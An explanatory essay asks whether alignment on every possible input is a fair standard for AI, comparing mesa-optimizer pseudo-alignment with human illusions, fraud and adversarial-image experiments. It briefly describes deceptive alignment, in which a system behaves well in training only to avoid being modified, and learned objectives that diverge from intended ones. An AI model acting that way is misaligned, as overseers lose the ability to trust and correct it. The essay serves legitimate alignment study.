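# Humans' own adversarial inputs, and whether alignment on every input is a fair standard

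## What it means to be aligned on every input, and how humans entered the argument

In AI safety research, robust alignment means that a trained AI system's own goal keeps agreeing with the goal its developers trained it for, even in situations that training never covered. On the strictest reading, the goals must agree on every possible input. People would seem to fail this test, because illusions, leading questions and well-planned frauds get them to see, believe or do things they would otherwise reject. Yet most people are safe enough to live next to. A recurring argument in the field is that the strict reading is therefore too demanding for machines.

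Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a model, usually a neural network with very many adjustable values called parameters, and a formula that scores what the model does. A learning algorithm then changes the parameters a little at a time to raise the score. The goal that the formula expresses is called the base objective. For a program learning chess, the formula could simply give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

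An input is anything the system receives, such as a photograph, a sentence or the layout of a maze. The system's input distribution is the range of inputs it receives and how often it receives each one. The distribution during training normally differs from the one during deployment, the period of real use that follows.

An adversarial input is one that a person or an automatic search has chosen or built to make a system go wrong. Often it is an ordinary input plus a perturbation, meaning a small change such as a shift in an image's pixel values. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes adversarial examples as perturbations "optimized to mislead models". Such inputs can be so rare that ordinary use never produces one. A system that fails on one input in a billion will pass almost any random test of a few thousand cases,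 but it still fails an every-input standard, as does a system that is wrong half the time.

### The 2019 definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when training produces a system with a goal of its own. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for anything. Most image classifiers are not optimizers either. When the learning algorithm happens to produce a model that does search, the paper calls the model a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective, which this report calls the learned objective.

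Nobody writes the learned objective down. It is whatever training happened to find. The paper sets out the relationship in two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the parameters, π is a policy (a rule that turns inputs into actions) and 𝔼 is an average over the inputs. On the left, training picks the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. On the right, the system picks the policy that does best by its own objective, assuming it plans perfectly. Training therefore scores only the system's behaviour, so two systems with different objectives get the same score if they behave the same way on the training data.

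The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. Its base objective is 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. On those mazes a second objective, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, gives identical scores. Now put the trained agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If it heads for the blue doors, it has learned the base objective. If it heads for the red objects, it has learned the other one, and it pursues it with undiminished skill. (It might also just get lost, which would be a failure of ability and tell us little about its goal.)

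The door-seeker is robustly aligned, which the paper defines as having a learned objective that agrees robustly with the base objective "across distributions". The red-seeker is pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly across possible future data from testing, deployment or further training.

Hubinger and colleagues expect pseudo-alignment to be the common case, because a limited set of training environments usually fits many objectives, only one of which is intended. Richer data would help, though not always. In another of their toy cases, pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward comes with the light. In principle, the delay shows that the reward depends on the light and not on the button press. But a system that values button presses and one that values lamplight will both press the button as often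 as they can, so selecting on behaviour cannot separate them.

### From "across distributions" to every input

One sentence in the paper suggests the strictest reading of "across": for a pseudo-aligned system, "there will be environments in which the base and mesa- objectives diverge". If the existence of such environments is what separates pseudo-alignment from robust alignment, then a robustly aligned system has none. Under this every-input standard, a system is robustly aligned if its objectives diverge on no member of X, the set of all possible inputs, and pseudo-aligned if they diverge on at least one.

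The step assumes that a single diverging environment is enough to make a system pseudo-aligned. The sentence supports only the claim that pseudo-aligned systems have diverging environments. A reader who takes "robustly" to mean something like "dependably" can still call a system robustly aligned despite a disagreement on some bizarre input.

However, the paper's account of approximation favours the strict reading. If the base objective is too complicated for a network to represent exactly, Hubinger and colleagues write, even the best-aligned version of that network will not be perfectly robustly aligned, because some error remains between the objective and the network's internal version of it. They later drop the "perfectly" and say that such a system can only be approximately aligned. Their glossary classifies approximate alignment as a kind of pseudo-alignment, and they name no threshold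 below which the error stops mattering. If every finite system has some error of this sort, none can meet the standard, which is the subject of "Whether any finite mind could be right on every input".

The glossary, by contrast, defines robust alignment in terms of distributions and never mentions every input. A distribution weights inputs by how often they occur, so an input that almost never occurs barely changes an average. The two readings are the ends of one scale. Let d(x) be the disagreement between the objectives on input x, and require the average of d to stay within a tolerance ε on every distribution in a chosen family. With three or four realistic distributions and a modest ε, this is an ordinary engineering requirement. If the family contains all distributions, including those that put their whole weight on one input, and ε is zero, it becomes the every-input standard. Someone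 who hunts for bad inputs is in effect choosing a distribution concentrated on the worst ones.

The paper does not require the far end of this scale in practice. For the AI systems of 2019, it accepts a shift between training and deployment if the shift is small in the ways that matter to the task. It does not extend this to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training only to avoid being modified (see "Weaker standards and what each would let through"). One possible remedy it proposes is adversarial training on environments from a very wide distribution. For each wrong objective that training could reach more easily than the right one, these environments would have to include a situation in which the two objectives conflict and the system has reason to follow the right one. If the ease of reaching an objective depends on its length in bits, the difficulty of doing this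 grows exponentially with the complexity of the base objective.

A system could also be aligned on every input without anyone being able to prove it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. He relies partly on a recent result by Agarwal about deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property over its full input domain. This problem is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. Großmann grants that these are worst-case results, and a restricted system may be easy to check. The results also don't rule out a system that is aligned on every input.

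The 2019 definition concerns what a system is aiming at, and Hubinger and colleagues expressly allow that a robustly aligned system can make mistakes with bad results. If a maze agent whose goal is to reach doors walks into a painted one, it has misperceived its surroundings, but its goal hasn't changed. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) repeats the 2019 terms but introduces the problem more loosely, as whether a system "robustly fulfills" its given objective. A system can fail to do that because it misperceives its surroundings as well as because it has the wrong goal. The distinction between these two kinds of failure will matter a great deal when the standard is applied to people.

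### The argument from human fallibility

Humans came into this discussion partly as a warning. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai notes that machine learning systems have trouble with adversarial examples and unfamiliar distributions, and sees no reason to expect human value functions to be free of it. He worries that even AI systems that count as aligned could unintentionally corrupt human values. The wiki page *Human safety problem* pairs known AI failures with human ones, such as reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) with drug addiction. It also quotes a description of humans as badly designed AIs that have passed safety tests only for "a very narrow distribution of inputs".

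The same observation can support a more lenient view of machines. If people have such gaps and still deserve trust, then perhaps the gaps are tolerable. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Robust alignment demands that the learned objective agree with the base objective on every possible input. As shown above, this is one reading among several, and "Weaker standards and what each would let through" examines the alternatives.
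2. Every person has inputs on which they act against what they value. "Deciding what counts as a human error" settles what such an act would be; the evidence follows in "Inputs that fool the human eye" and "Inputs that change human choices and beliefs".
3. We still call some people trustworthy, and with good reason. "Comparing people and machines on equal terms" tests whether this trust carries over.
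4. So the standard asks too much.

The conclusion follows only with a further premise, roughly that a standard for machines is unreasonable if someone we rightly trust would fail it. One can accept the first three steps and reject this premise. Perhaps we trust a neighbour because hardly anyone spends their days searching for the exact message that would make him behave badly, while a machine may face such a search daily, or carry one out itself while planning. Much of the argument's force depends on this point, which is discussed further in "Who or what would find the bad inputs".

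Two related complaints sound like this argument, but they are about how good the goal has to be, whereas the every-input standard is about whether the system has adopted the base objective, good or bad. Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticizes what he calls robust grading as unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. Robust grading is the attempt to capture what people want in the training formula so fully that a capable agent could safely pursue the formula itself. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* argues that the demand for AI values we would be happy to see optimized more or less arbitrarily hard is the wrong thing to focus on.

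### Evolution's goal and a person's own values

Humans also appear in the 2019 paper, in a comparison that readers easily confuse with the one at issue. Natural selection, to a first approximation, favours organisms according to how well they spread their genes. In the paper's terms, evolution is the learning process, genetic fitness is its base objective, and the human brain is an optimizer that the process produced. But people hardly care about the frequency of their genes, and some decide to have no children. They are pseudo-aligned with genetic fitness because they care instead about food, company, comfort and sex, which went together with reproduction in the ancestral environment.

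Hubinger and colleagues explain why this was to be expected. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas using pain as a guide takes far less computation. They also warn that the analogy is only evocative and will not stand up to intense scrutiny.

The argument from human fallibility instead judges people by their own values, and from here on "human failure" means failure by that standard. A woman who wants to keep her savings for her daughter, but is tricked over the phone into sending them to a stranger, has failed by her own values. A man who uses contraception has failed only by evolution's standard, and needs no adversary to do so. Nobody thinks him untrustworthy for it, so his case is not evidence for or against step 3.

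This yardstick is hard to apply to a person. The maze agent's base objective is a formula that anyone can look up. A person has no such formula, so something else has to take its place, perhaps what she would endorse after calm reflection. It is then unclear whether the telephone call changed her values for ten minutes or gave her false beliefs about how to serve unchanged values. Under the 2019 definition, only a change of values would count as a divergence of objectives.

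### What "fair" could mean

A standard might be unfair because no mind could meet it. Human failures are weak evidence that no mind could, since they show only that one kind of mind falls short.

The standard might also be unfair because it treats people and machines unequally. If testers can try a million variants of an image on a network but show a volunteer only ten, the network's worse result is partly due to the difference in testing. There can be good reasons for unequal treatment, but anyone defending it has to state them.

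The remaining sense is practical and concerns whether the standard helps to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. A pass-or-fail test that everything fails cannot do that. It can still be worth keeping as an ideal to measure distance from, so a standard that is unfair in the first sense may be useful in this one. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument are the most relevant here, because if trustworthy people fail the test, then failing it does not show that something is dangerous. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar allowance for machines. It argues that an aligned main system would not necessarily be dangerous just because adversaries can exploit it. The paper is more concerned about weaknesses in the helper systems that developers use to align the main system, because those weaknesses can damage the main system's alignment.

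Großmann considers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough, and agrees that many applications do not need perfect behaviour. He replies that rare failures add up when a system is used millions of times, and that they can spread from one system to others. If a person and an AI system both fail on one decision in a million, a person who makes a hundred decisions a day will fail about once every 27 years on average. A system that handles a hundred million requests a day will fail about a hundred times a day.

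## Deciding what counts as a human error

To say that an input fooled someone, we need to know what she should have answered. Let r(x) be a person's response to an input x, and let a(x) be the reference answer we judge it against. She makes an error on x if r(x) differs from a(x). If we use her own response as the reference, a(x) equals r(x) on every input, so nobody can build an adversarial input for her, and she passes the every-input standard even if swindlers repeatedly trick her out of her money. If a(x) is instead the answer of a flawless calculator, she fails on most long multiplications even without an adversary. Whether every person has inputs on which they go wrong therefore depends heavily on the choice of a(x).

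Image recognition researchers had to decide what counts as a human error when they began to test people as well as machines. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, studied whether images built to fool neural networks also sway people who see them only briefly (see "Inputs that fool the human eye"). They define adversarial examples by the mistakes an attacker intends them to cause, and correct two common misreadings of this definition.

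A human error is a departure from the correct answer, not from human judgement. Some readers define "mistake" the second way, which would make adversarial examples for humans impossible by definition. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. People in a hurry are probably bad at this (2,021 may look prime at a glance, but it is 43 times 47), and we want a model to give the correct answer, not the human one. The attacker's change can also be visible. Other readers think it has to be invisible, but that would rule out human cases too, because someone who now sees a dog where she used to see a cat has perceived a change.

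The paper acknowledges that it is hard to define a mistake for photographs. Once someone has altered the pixels, the image probably no longer matches any real scene, so we can't determine the correct label by checking what was in front of the camera. The paper therefore counts a response to the altered image as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered one. This rule assumes that a small perturbation cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of something else, and the assumption weakens as the perturbation grows. The paper reproduces a picture of a cat from earlier work, altered so that a network would call it a computer even after rotations and similar changes. Parts of the altered picture look like a computer to people too, so someone who answers "computer" might just be describing what the picture now shows.

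An experimenter does not need a reference answer to test whether an alteration influences people. They can show people the original and altered versions and compare the responses. But a difference does not show which response was wrong.

### Four candidate references

Where there is an external fact, it is the obvious reference. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, but a ruler shows that they are equal, even if the drawing fools everyone who looks at it. However, this reference counts ignorance as error. ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs that Elsayed and colleagues used, has classes as specific as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". Typical people may not know these, so the researchers merged some of them into six familiar classes such as dog and snake. Someone who cannot name the breed lacks knowledge but has not been tricked.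 Judging by external fact also leaves out the evidence a person had. By this reference, a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because someone falsified the laboratory report has made an error, while a colleague who guesses the right drug has not.

We could instead ask what the same person would answer with unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues used this idea to set the size of their perturbations, making them large enough to notice but small enough that a person without a time limit would still say the object was the same. This test separates hasty mistakes from things the person cannot do at all, and it needs no outside authority. But time only helps if what she needs to correct the error is already in the input or in her head. She can stare at the two lines for an hour and they will still look unequal. Reasoning has a similar limit. In the discussion under his 2018 essay on neglected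 safety problems, Dai grants that people might eventually reason their way to correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but he suspects this may hold only for the small fraction who are especially good at it. He also expects that some arguments are extremely persuasive but wrong, and a person could study one for years and become more convinced.

Other people's agreement is easy to collect and evens out individual mistakes. The working rule for altered photographs already relies on it in part, since the label on the unaltered picture is a human judgement. But agreement is a poor standard when most people make the same error. If everyone else in a room sees two equal lines as unequal, the one person who trusts the ruler counts as mistaken. So does an abolitionist in a town where almost everybody approves of slavery.

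When we ask other people whether someone made an error, it matters a great deal whether they received the same manipulated input. If they did, the adversary has fooled them too. Labels on unaltered photographs avoid this problem because the people who supplied them never saw the perturbation. For a telephone fraud, the equivalent is to ask friends who did not take the call.

Finally, the reference could be what the person would conclude if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them over calmly. Here she gets the ruler and the true laboratory report, not just more time with the false one. We still judge her by her own values rather than her neighbours'. But nobody can observe what she would conclude under these conditions, so somebody has to guess, and the guess depends on which facts they consider relevant and how they imagine her thinking about them.

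These difficulties are manageable for sight and arithmetic, because an experimenter can usually check a person's answer with a ruler, a calculation or the label of the unaltered picture.

### How values could be wrong by their own light

No measurement can settle what a person should want, and a commenter under Dai's essay used this to object to the idea of adversarial inputs for human values. We call an image classifier wrong because its judgement differs from ours or from the facts. But if the aim is to align an AI with a person's values, those values are the ground truth, and the commenter asked how they could be misaligned with themselves. They could fail to match an objective morality, if there is one, but then we should probably align the AI with that morality instead. The commenter accepted that a person's values may be inconsistent, conflicting and always changing, but thought these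 were different problems.

Dai replied that he had no formal account. His intuition is that a person's values probably make sense only in a small range of possible situations and are more or less random outside it, much as a kitchen scale would show a meaningless number if a car rolled over it. We should not treat the random part as what the person really wants and try to maximize it.

The commenter still objected that every basic value is arbitrary in the sense that nothing further justifies it, since if we value one thing for the sake of another, the other is the basic value. The commenter also argued that a person comparing two completely alien situations might be indifferent between them. If someone then persuades her to prefer one, this looks more like a change in her beliefs about the situations than a change in her values. As an example from ordinary politics, the commenter could not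 say whether society should invest in education or healthcare, mostly because they did not know what the results would be.

Dai suggested in reply that arbitrariness comes in degrees. A value that someone learned as a child about familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one that appeared because cosmic rays hit her brain, and a random extrapolation is closer to the cosmic ray case. But he also partly accepted the objection. Perhaps, he said, our values apply to our mental models of the world rather than directly to the world, so that in a sufficiently alien situation we fail to build a model and have nothing to evaluate. The model-building may then have its own adversarial inputs. His example is that many ineffective charities may be adversarial inputs to the part of the brain that estimates how much we are helping others.

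The charity example is better evidence for the commenter than for Dai. The donor wanted to help people and still does, but she is mistaken about what the charity achieves. If most apparent failures of value are like this, they come from mistaken beliefs rather than different objectives. In the remaining cases, a person understands the situation well and still acts on a desire that she would reject.

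Another commenter, an alignment researcher, described those cases as inputs on which people behave badly as judged by idealized versions of themselves that they endorse. The commenter did not think many people would dispute that such inputs exist. This description resolves the puzzle because the response r(x) and the reference a(x) come from different versions of the same person. For example, a gambler at three in the morning wants only to play the next hand. The next day, rested and looking at his bank statement, he wants the casino to ban him for life. Here r(x) comes from the man at the table and a(x) from the man he would choose to be judged by. They can conflict whether or not there is an objective morality.

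Being able to identify the situations in which our values go wrong does not make us immune to them. One participant argued that it does. On this view, if we can never identify these situations, the problem is hopeless, and if we can, as we do with addiction to social media, then our complete values never went wrong. But people often recognize an addiction two years late, or recognize it at once and open the app anyway, and a standard about behaviour on inputs has to count what they do when the input arrives.

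Dai places the faults in strange situations far from everyday life, but some of our everyday values may be faulty too. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that shows them to be "epistemically defective". Roughly, if we hold a value because it helped our ancestors to have children, and would hold it whether or not it was correct, then our conviction is no evidence that it is correct. This argument doesn't fault people for having fewer children than they could. It could apply to a value as ordinary as caring more about one's own child than about a stranger's. Dale and Saad hold that, on a wide range of approaches, solving the alignment problem requires addressing these arguments carefully, because the arguments support drastic revisions to human values.

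That makes the reflective self an awkward reference. A fully informed self would know the debunking arguments. If she accepted them, she might differ so much from the actual person that most of the person's everyday actions would count as errors.

### Whether reflection is a safe judge

In another post, on human safety problems, Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter took the opposite view, that reflection goes astray and is dangerous, and that low-level instincts are the safety check. Someone might, on reflection, believe a theory that society must kill a whole class of people to reach a golden age, while his gut tells him that killing so many people is wrong. If his reflective self is the standard for judging errors, his hesitation is the error.

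Dai answered that our instincts come from a very narrow range of experience, and we cannot trust them beyond it. He imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. She has to decide whether she may shut it down, whether it helps to save the game first if she never plans to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game elsewhere. Her instincts give her little guidance on these questions. Never shutting the game down isn't a safe choice either, because if shutting it down would be fine, she is wasting resources that could do more good if used differently.

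What happened next in the discussion partly supports the other side. A participant answered the questions with a principle taken from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes any irreversible destruction of unique knowledge and perspectives. Dai tested the principle on two computers that are cut off from each other, except that one can send a signal that blows up the other. One creature lives in each, and the creature with the button gets a small reward for pressing it. On Dai's reading of the principle it should press, since it never had access to the other's knowledge and so loses nothing. Dai rejected this because, intuitively, what the creatures experience ought to count. So even while defending reflection, he used an intuition to throw out a theory. (The participant replied that the principle was meant for real-life situations, and not for every imaginable one.)

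Dai later said that instinct and explicit reasoning should act as checks on each other. When they disagree we feel confused, and the confusion is a warning. He acknowledged that this can fail. Both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone badly wants a conclusion and reasons towards it, or one can feel so certain that we ignore the other. And when we are confused about our own values, it isn't clear what the safe course of action is.

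We could include the cross-check in the reference by defining a(x) as the answer on which a person's informed reflection and her instincts agree. This would protect against the murderous theory. But where they disagree, or where she has no instinct, there would be no reference answer, and we could not say whether she had passed or failed. Those are mostly unfamiliar inputs, which is also where the every-input standard mainly differs from milder ones.

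The conditions of reflection also cause problems. One participant worried that an idealized person thinking in safe and comfortable surroundings would lack important experiences, citing a writer who considered waterboarding acceptable until he underwent it. Another replied that the idealized person could choose any experience she thought would improve her views. That seems right, though she would first have to realize what she was missing. Participants also briefly discussed the possibility that a selfish person's idealized version would look after itself instead of the real person.

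### One bad investment under all four references

Suppose Ana, a retired teacher, has saved 40,000 euros towards a flat for her granddaughter. Over three evenings, a salesman persuades her to put all of it into a company that builds holiday homes. His brochure leaves out a large loan that the company probably can't repay. Several friends from her choir hear the same pitch and invest too. The company collapses, and Ana loses all the money she invested.

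Ana made an error by the standard of external fact, which here is whether the investment made or lost money. The brochure does not mention the loan, so she would still have invested if she had unlimited time to study it, and by that standard she made no error. Her friends agreed with her, so she made no error by the standard of agreement either. If she had known about the loan and thought it over, she would have refused, so she made an error by the standard of her own reflective judgment. The table changes one detail of the story at a time.

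| Version of the story | External fact | Unlimited time | Other people | Reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As told above | Error | No error | No error | Error |
| By luck the company survives and Ana makes a profit | No error | No error | No error | Error |
| A midnight deadline rushed her, and with a week to think she would have refused | Error | Error | No error | Error |
| We ask friends who never met the salesman, and they would refuse | Error | No error | Error | Error |
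| Even knowing about the loan, she would on reflection gamble on a large gain | Error | No error | No error | No error |

Each change reverses exactly one verdict, so none of the four references can replace another. In the second row, only the reflective self counts a lucky escape as an error, which seems right if we want to know how easily someone could cheat Ana again.

But in the story as told, Ana's objective never changed. She wanted the flat for her granddaughter both before and after the salesman came, and he deceived her about how to achieve that. Her case shows that some inputs lead people to choose badly, but it is not evidence about whether any inputs change their values.

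Suppose instead that a different salesman hides nothing about the company and spends the three evenings on Ana's priorities. He tells her that she has given enough to her family and that it is time she had some excitement. By the third evening she believes him, and she invests because she now wants the thrill more than the flat. If she loses the money, external fact can show that she is poorer, but not that she was wrong to want the thrill. With unlimited time to think, she might stay convinced, and her friends may well disagree with one another. Her reflective self would judge the investment an error if it started from the values she held the day before the first visit, but might not if it started from those she held after the last one.

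A good test of whether Ana's new priorities are an error is whether she would keep them after learning exactly how the other person brought them about. She might well drop the priorities the salesman gave her, but keep those she got from a good friend who spent three evenings persuading her, after forty years of self-denial, that she was allowed to spend money on herself. Judging by the priorities she held before either of them persuaded her would be a worse test, because it would count the friend's influence as an error too. The better test still relies on Ana's reflection, and a skilled enough persuader could prepare her for that question too.

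## Inputs that fool the human eye

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads look different in length, even to someone who has measured them. In Edward Adelson's checker shadow illusion, a cylinder casts a shadow across part of a checkerboard. One square in the light and one in the shadow are exactly the same shade of grey on the page, but the one in the shadow looks much paler. If you cover the rest of the picture, the two squares match, but they look different again when you uncover it.

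Viewers of the checker shadow illusion are wrong only about the shade of the ink. A square on a real board that sent this much light to the eye from inside a shadow would have to be pale, so viewers are right about the board in the picture. People usually need to know about objects and rarely about light levels.

### How a rule that is best on average produces illusions

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson argued in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (2002) that some motion illusions result from a rule for estimating motion that is best on average. The eye measures speed imprecisely, and most things in view stand still or move slowly. A good estimate should therefore combine each measurement with an expectation of slowness, and rely more on the expectation when the measurement is poor. Faint patterns give poor measurements, so by this rule a faint pattern should look slower than a bold one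 moving at the same speed, and to human viewers it does. The rule also explains why a thin, faint rhombus that moves straight to the right seems to drift diagonally.

A small calculation shows where the error comes from. Let speeds to the right be positive and speeds to the left negative. Suppose the speeds of everything a woman sees form a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 4, and the random noise in her measurements has a variance of 1. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then her measurement m multiplied by a fraction:

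$$\hat{s} = \frac{4}{4+1}\,m = 0.8\,m$$

An object passes at a speed of 10, and her measurement happens to be exactly right, but she sees it moving at 8. On a foggy day the noise has a variance of 4, so the fraction falls to 4/(4+4), or one half, and she sees the same object moving at 5.

For this object, she would have done better to trust the measurement. But the rule is more accurate on average over everything she sees. Its average squared error is 0.8 on a clear day, against 1 for the measurement alone, and 2 in fog, against 4. On a clear day, the rule does better than the measurement alone for objects slower than 3 in either direction, about 87% of what she sees, and worse for faster ones. A speed of 10 is five standard deviations from the centre, so only about one object in 1.7 million is that fast.

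She could not fix this by treating a measurement of 10 as a special case, because the objects that give her this measurement on a clear day have an average true speed of 8. Slower objects are so much more common that they produce most of the high readings. An adversary can therefore fool her without finding a fault in the rule, by repeatedly showing her very fast objects, preferably in fog.

The account explains certain errors about motion, but the illusion of the lines with arrowheads may have a different kind of cause. Still, the account shows that a mind can get some inputs wrong without being badly made.

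A viewer also doesn't have to believe what she sees. A carpenter can use a ruler to cut two planks to the same length even while an illusion makes them look unequal. She acts correctly because she has learned to distrust how the planks look. Even if she forgets the ruler and cuts the wrong plank, her objective hasn't changed, and neither has that of the maze agent that walks into a painted door.

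### Images built against networks and shown briefly to people

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts optical illusions, which people make by hand, with the adversarial examples that algorithms generate to fool networks. The difference matters for the standard of alignment on every input. If only a few dozen drawings fooled people, we could avoid them. But if an algorithm could turn any photograph into an illusion, there would be bad inputs close to nearly everything we look at.

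To fool a network, such an algorithm calculates how the network's answer would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then shifts all the pixels a little in the most harmful direction, and repeats this many times. Nobody can run this calculation on a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer, in which an adversarial input built against one system also works on another. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool one more. A layer in front of the networks imitated the eye by blurring the image more towards its edges, so that the algorithm could not exploit details people would not see. Each pixel could shift by up to 32 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

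The 38 participants sat 61 centimetres from a screen. An image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each, which interfere with further processing of the image. The participant then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. The exposure was short because people make some mistakes at this speed even on clean photographs, which makes a small additional effect measurable. A short exposure also leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the ten networks lack.

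The researchers mixed four kinds of image:

- a clean photograph, for example of a cat
- the photograph plus a perturbation that pushes the networks towards the other answer, dog
- the photograph plus the same perturbation turned upside down
- a photograph of something that fits neither answer, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation towards one of the two (here of up to 40 levels)

The upside-down perturbation is the key control. Any layer of noise can make a photograph harder to recognize, so worse performance on the altered cats would not by itself show that people saw something dog-like in them. Turned upside down, the perturbation has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the cat's ears and whiskers. If noise alone caused the mistakes, it should cause as many either way up. It doesn't for machines, since on two further networks that the algorithm had not used, the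 attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

People were less accurate on the altered photographs than on either kind of control. The table shows how many participants showed this pattern.

| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on clean photographs | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
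| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Counting a person once for each choice they worked on, 61 of 91 participants did worse with the perturbation the right way up than upside down. We would expect roughly half to do so if orientation made no difference. Averaged over all trials, the effect of orientation was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

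In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimate the additional errors at between 4 and 9 percentage points. The paper's first experiment appears to be a new analysis of the 2018 data rather than a replication, because the two papers share several researchers and have the same number of participants for every choice.

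The aeroplane images gave the cleaner result because both buttons were wrong, so noise that only hid the aeroplane could not have favoured one of them. Participants still chose the class the perturbation targeted more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. When Elsayed and colleagues sorted the answers by speed, they found the bias in the quicker answers but no significant bias in the slowest third.

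Two-button tasks can also mislead by limiting the answers people can give, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argued in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They re-examined earlier claims that people can tell how a network would label an adversarial image. When they controlled which images people saw and which answers were offered, agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance. Much of the apparent agreement came from educated guesses, for example when only one of the offered answers matched the colours in the image. The comparison with the upside-down perturbation is less open to this criticism, since the buttons are the same in both conditions. But the task doesn't show whether anyone would have called the cat a dog without a button labelled "dog".

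### Two explanations for the safety of unhurried viewers

People with no time limit generally gave the right answer for these images, though the evidence for this is less formal than the rest of the experiment. Elsayed and colleagues invite readers to look at the pictures, and they emailed 13 participants afterwards about one image of a spider that hurried participants often mistook for a snake.

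The researchers offer two explanations for why these images fool people less when they take a longer look. Both involve the many connections in the brain's visual areas that run backwards or sideways, which need time to act. These connections may make unhurried people fundamentally harder to fool, in which case engineers might copy them. Or unhurried people may remain highly vulnerable, but to different perturbations, which an algorithm that searches for weaknesses in networks without such connections would miss.

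Which explanation is right matters a great deal for the argument from human fallibility. If the first is right, human vision already resists this kind of attack, and it seems reasonable to ask the same of machines. If the second is right, human vision has only seemed robust because our attacks on it were weak. The 2018 results fit both explanations, and telling them apart required attacks designed with a better model of human vision.

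### Smaller changes and all the time in the world

Veerabadran and colleagues first removed the time limit. In a version of the cat-or-dog task with 50 new participants, the error rate was 13.5% on altered photographs and 8.9% on the controls, so the large perturbations cause some mistakes even when people can look for as long as they like. The researchers caution that a perturbation of 32 levels that lines up with the cat may simply cover the parts of the picture that people need, while the control version covers less important parts.

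Their main experiments avoid this problem because participants never had to say what the picture showed. They saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they wanted and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The perturbations ranged from 2 levels, which is tiny, to 16, which is only half the size of the changes in 2018.

The three experiments used different pairs, because each kind of pair has a weakness that another lacks. In one experiment, with 389 participants, both pictures showed a cat, and the perturbations made one more cat-like to the networks and the other less so. This is a natural question, but a perturbation could also make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In another, with 396 participants, the photograph showed something else, and one version had a perturbation towards "cat" while the other had the same perturbation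 in mirror image. This equalizes the amount of noise, though people might have noticed that one of the two looked more distorted. (They could indeed see this, but a further check suggested that they didn't base their choices on it.)

The best-controlled experiment showed 389 participants two versions of the same image, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their choices changed to match the question. Sharpness or distortion could not explain this, because the pictures stayed the same. The weakness is that the question is close to nonsense, and participants may have understood it in different ways.

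In all three experiments, people's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks'. They chose the predicted picture 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the experiment with two cats, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation. With a perturbation of 2 levels, participants in the omelette experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 85.3% for a network that the algorithm had not attacked.

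A difference of two percentage points is very small for one viewer, but if a million viewers each made one such choice, there would be about 20,000 more choices in the predicted direction than expected by chance. Both research teams worry that someone could exploit this effect, for example by altering a politician's photograph to look less trustworthy. Neither team tested this, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether an attack can target a quality like trustworthiness.

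Everyone could see that the picture showed an omelette, and there is no correct answer to which of two omelettes is more like a cat, so the participants' choices were not mistakes. People asked to name single altered pictures made relatively few mistakes, even at 16 levels. So the experiments show that unhurried people are sensitive to the same faint patterns as networks, but not that these patterns make them misidentify things.

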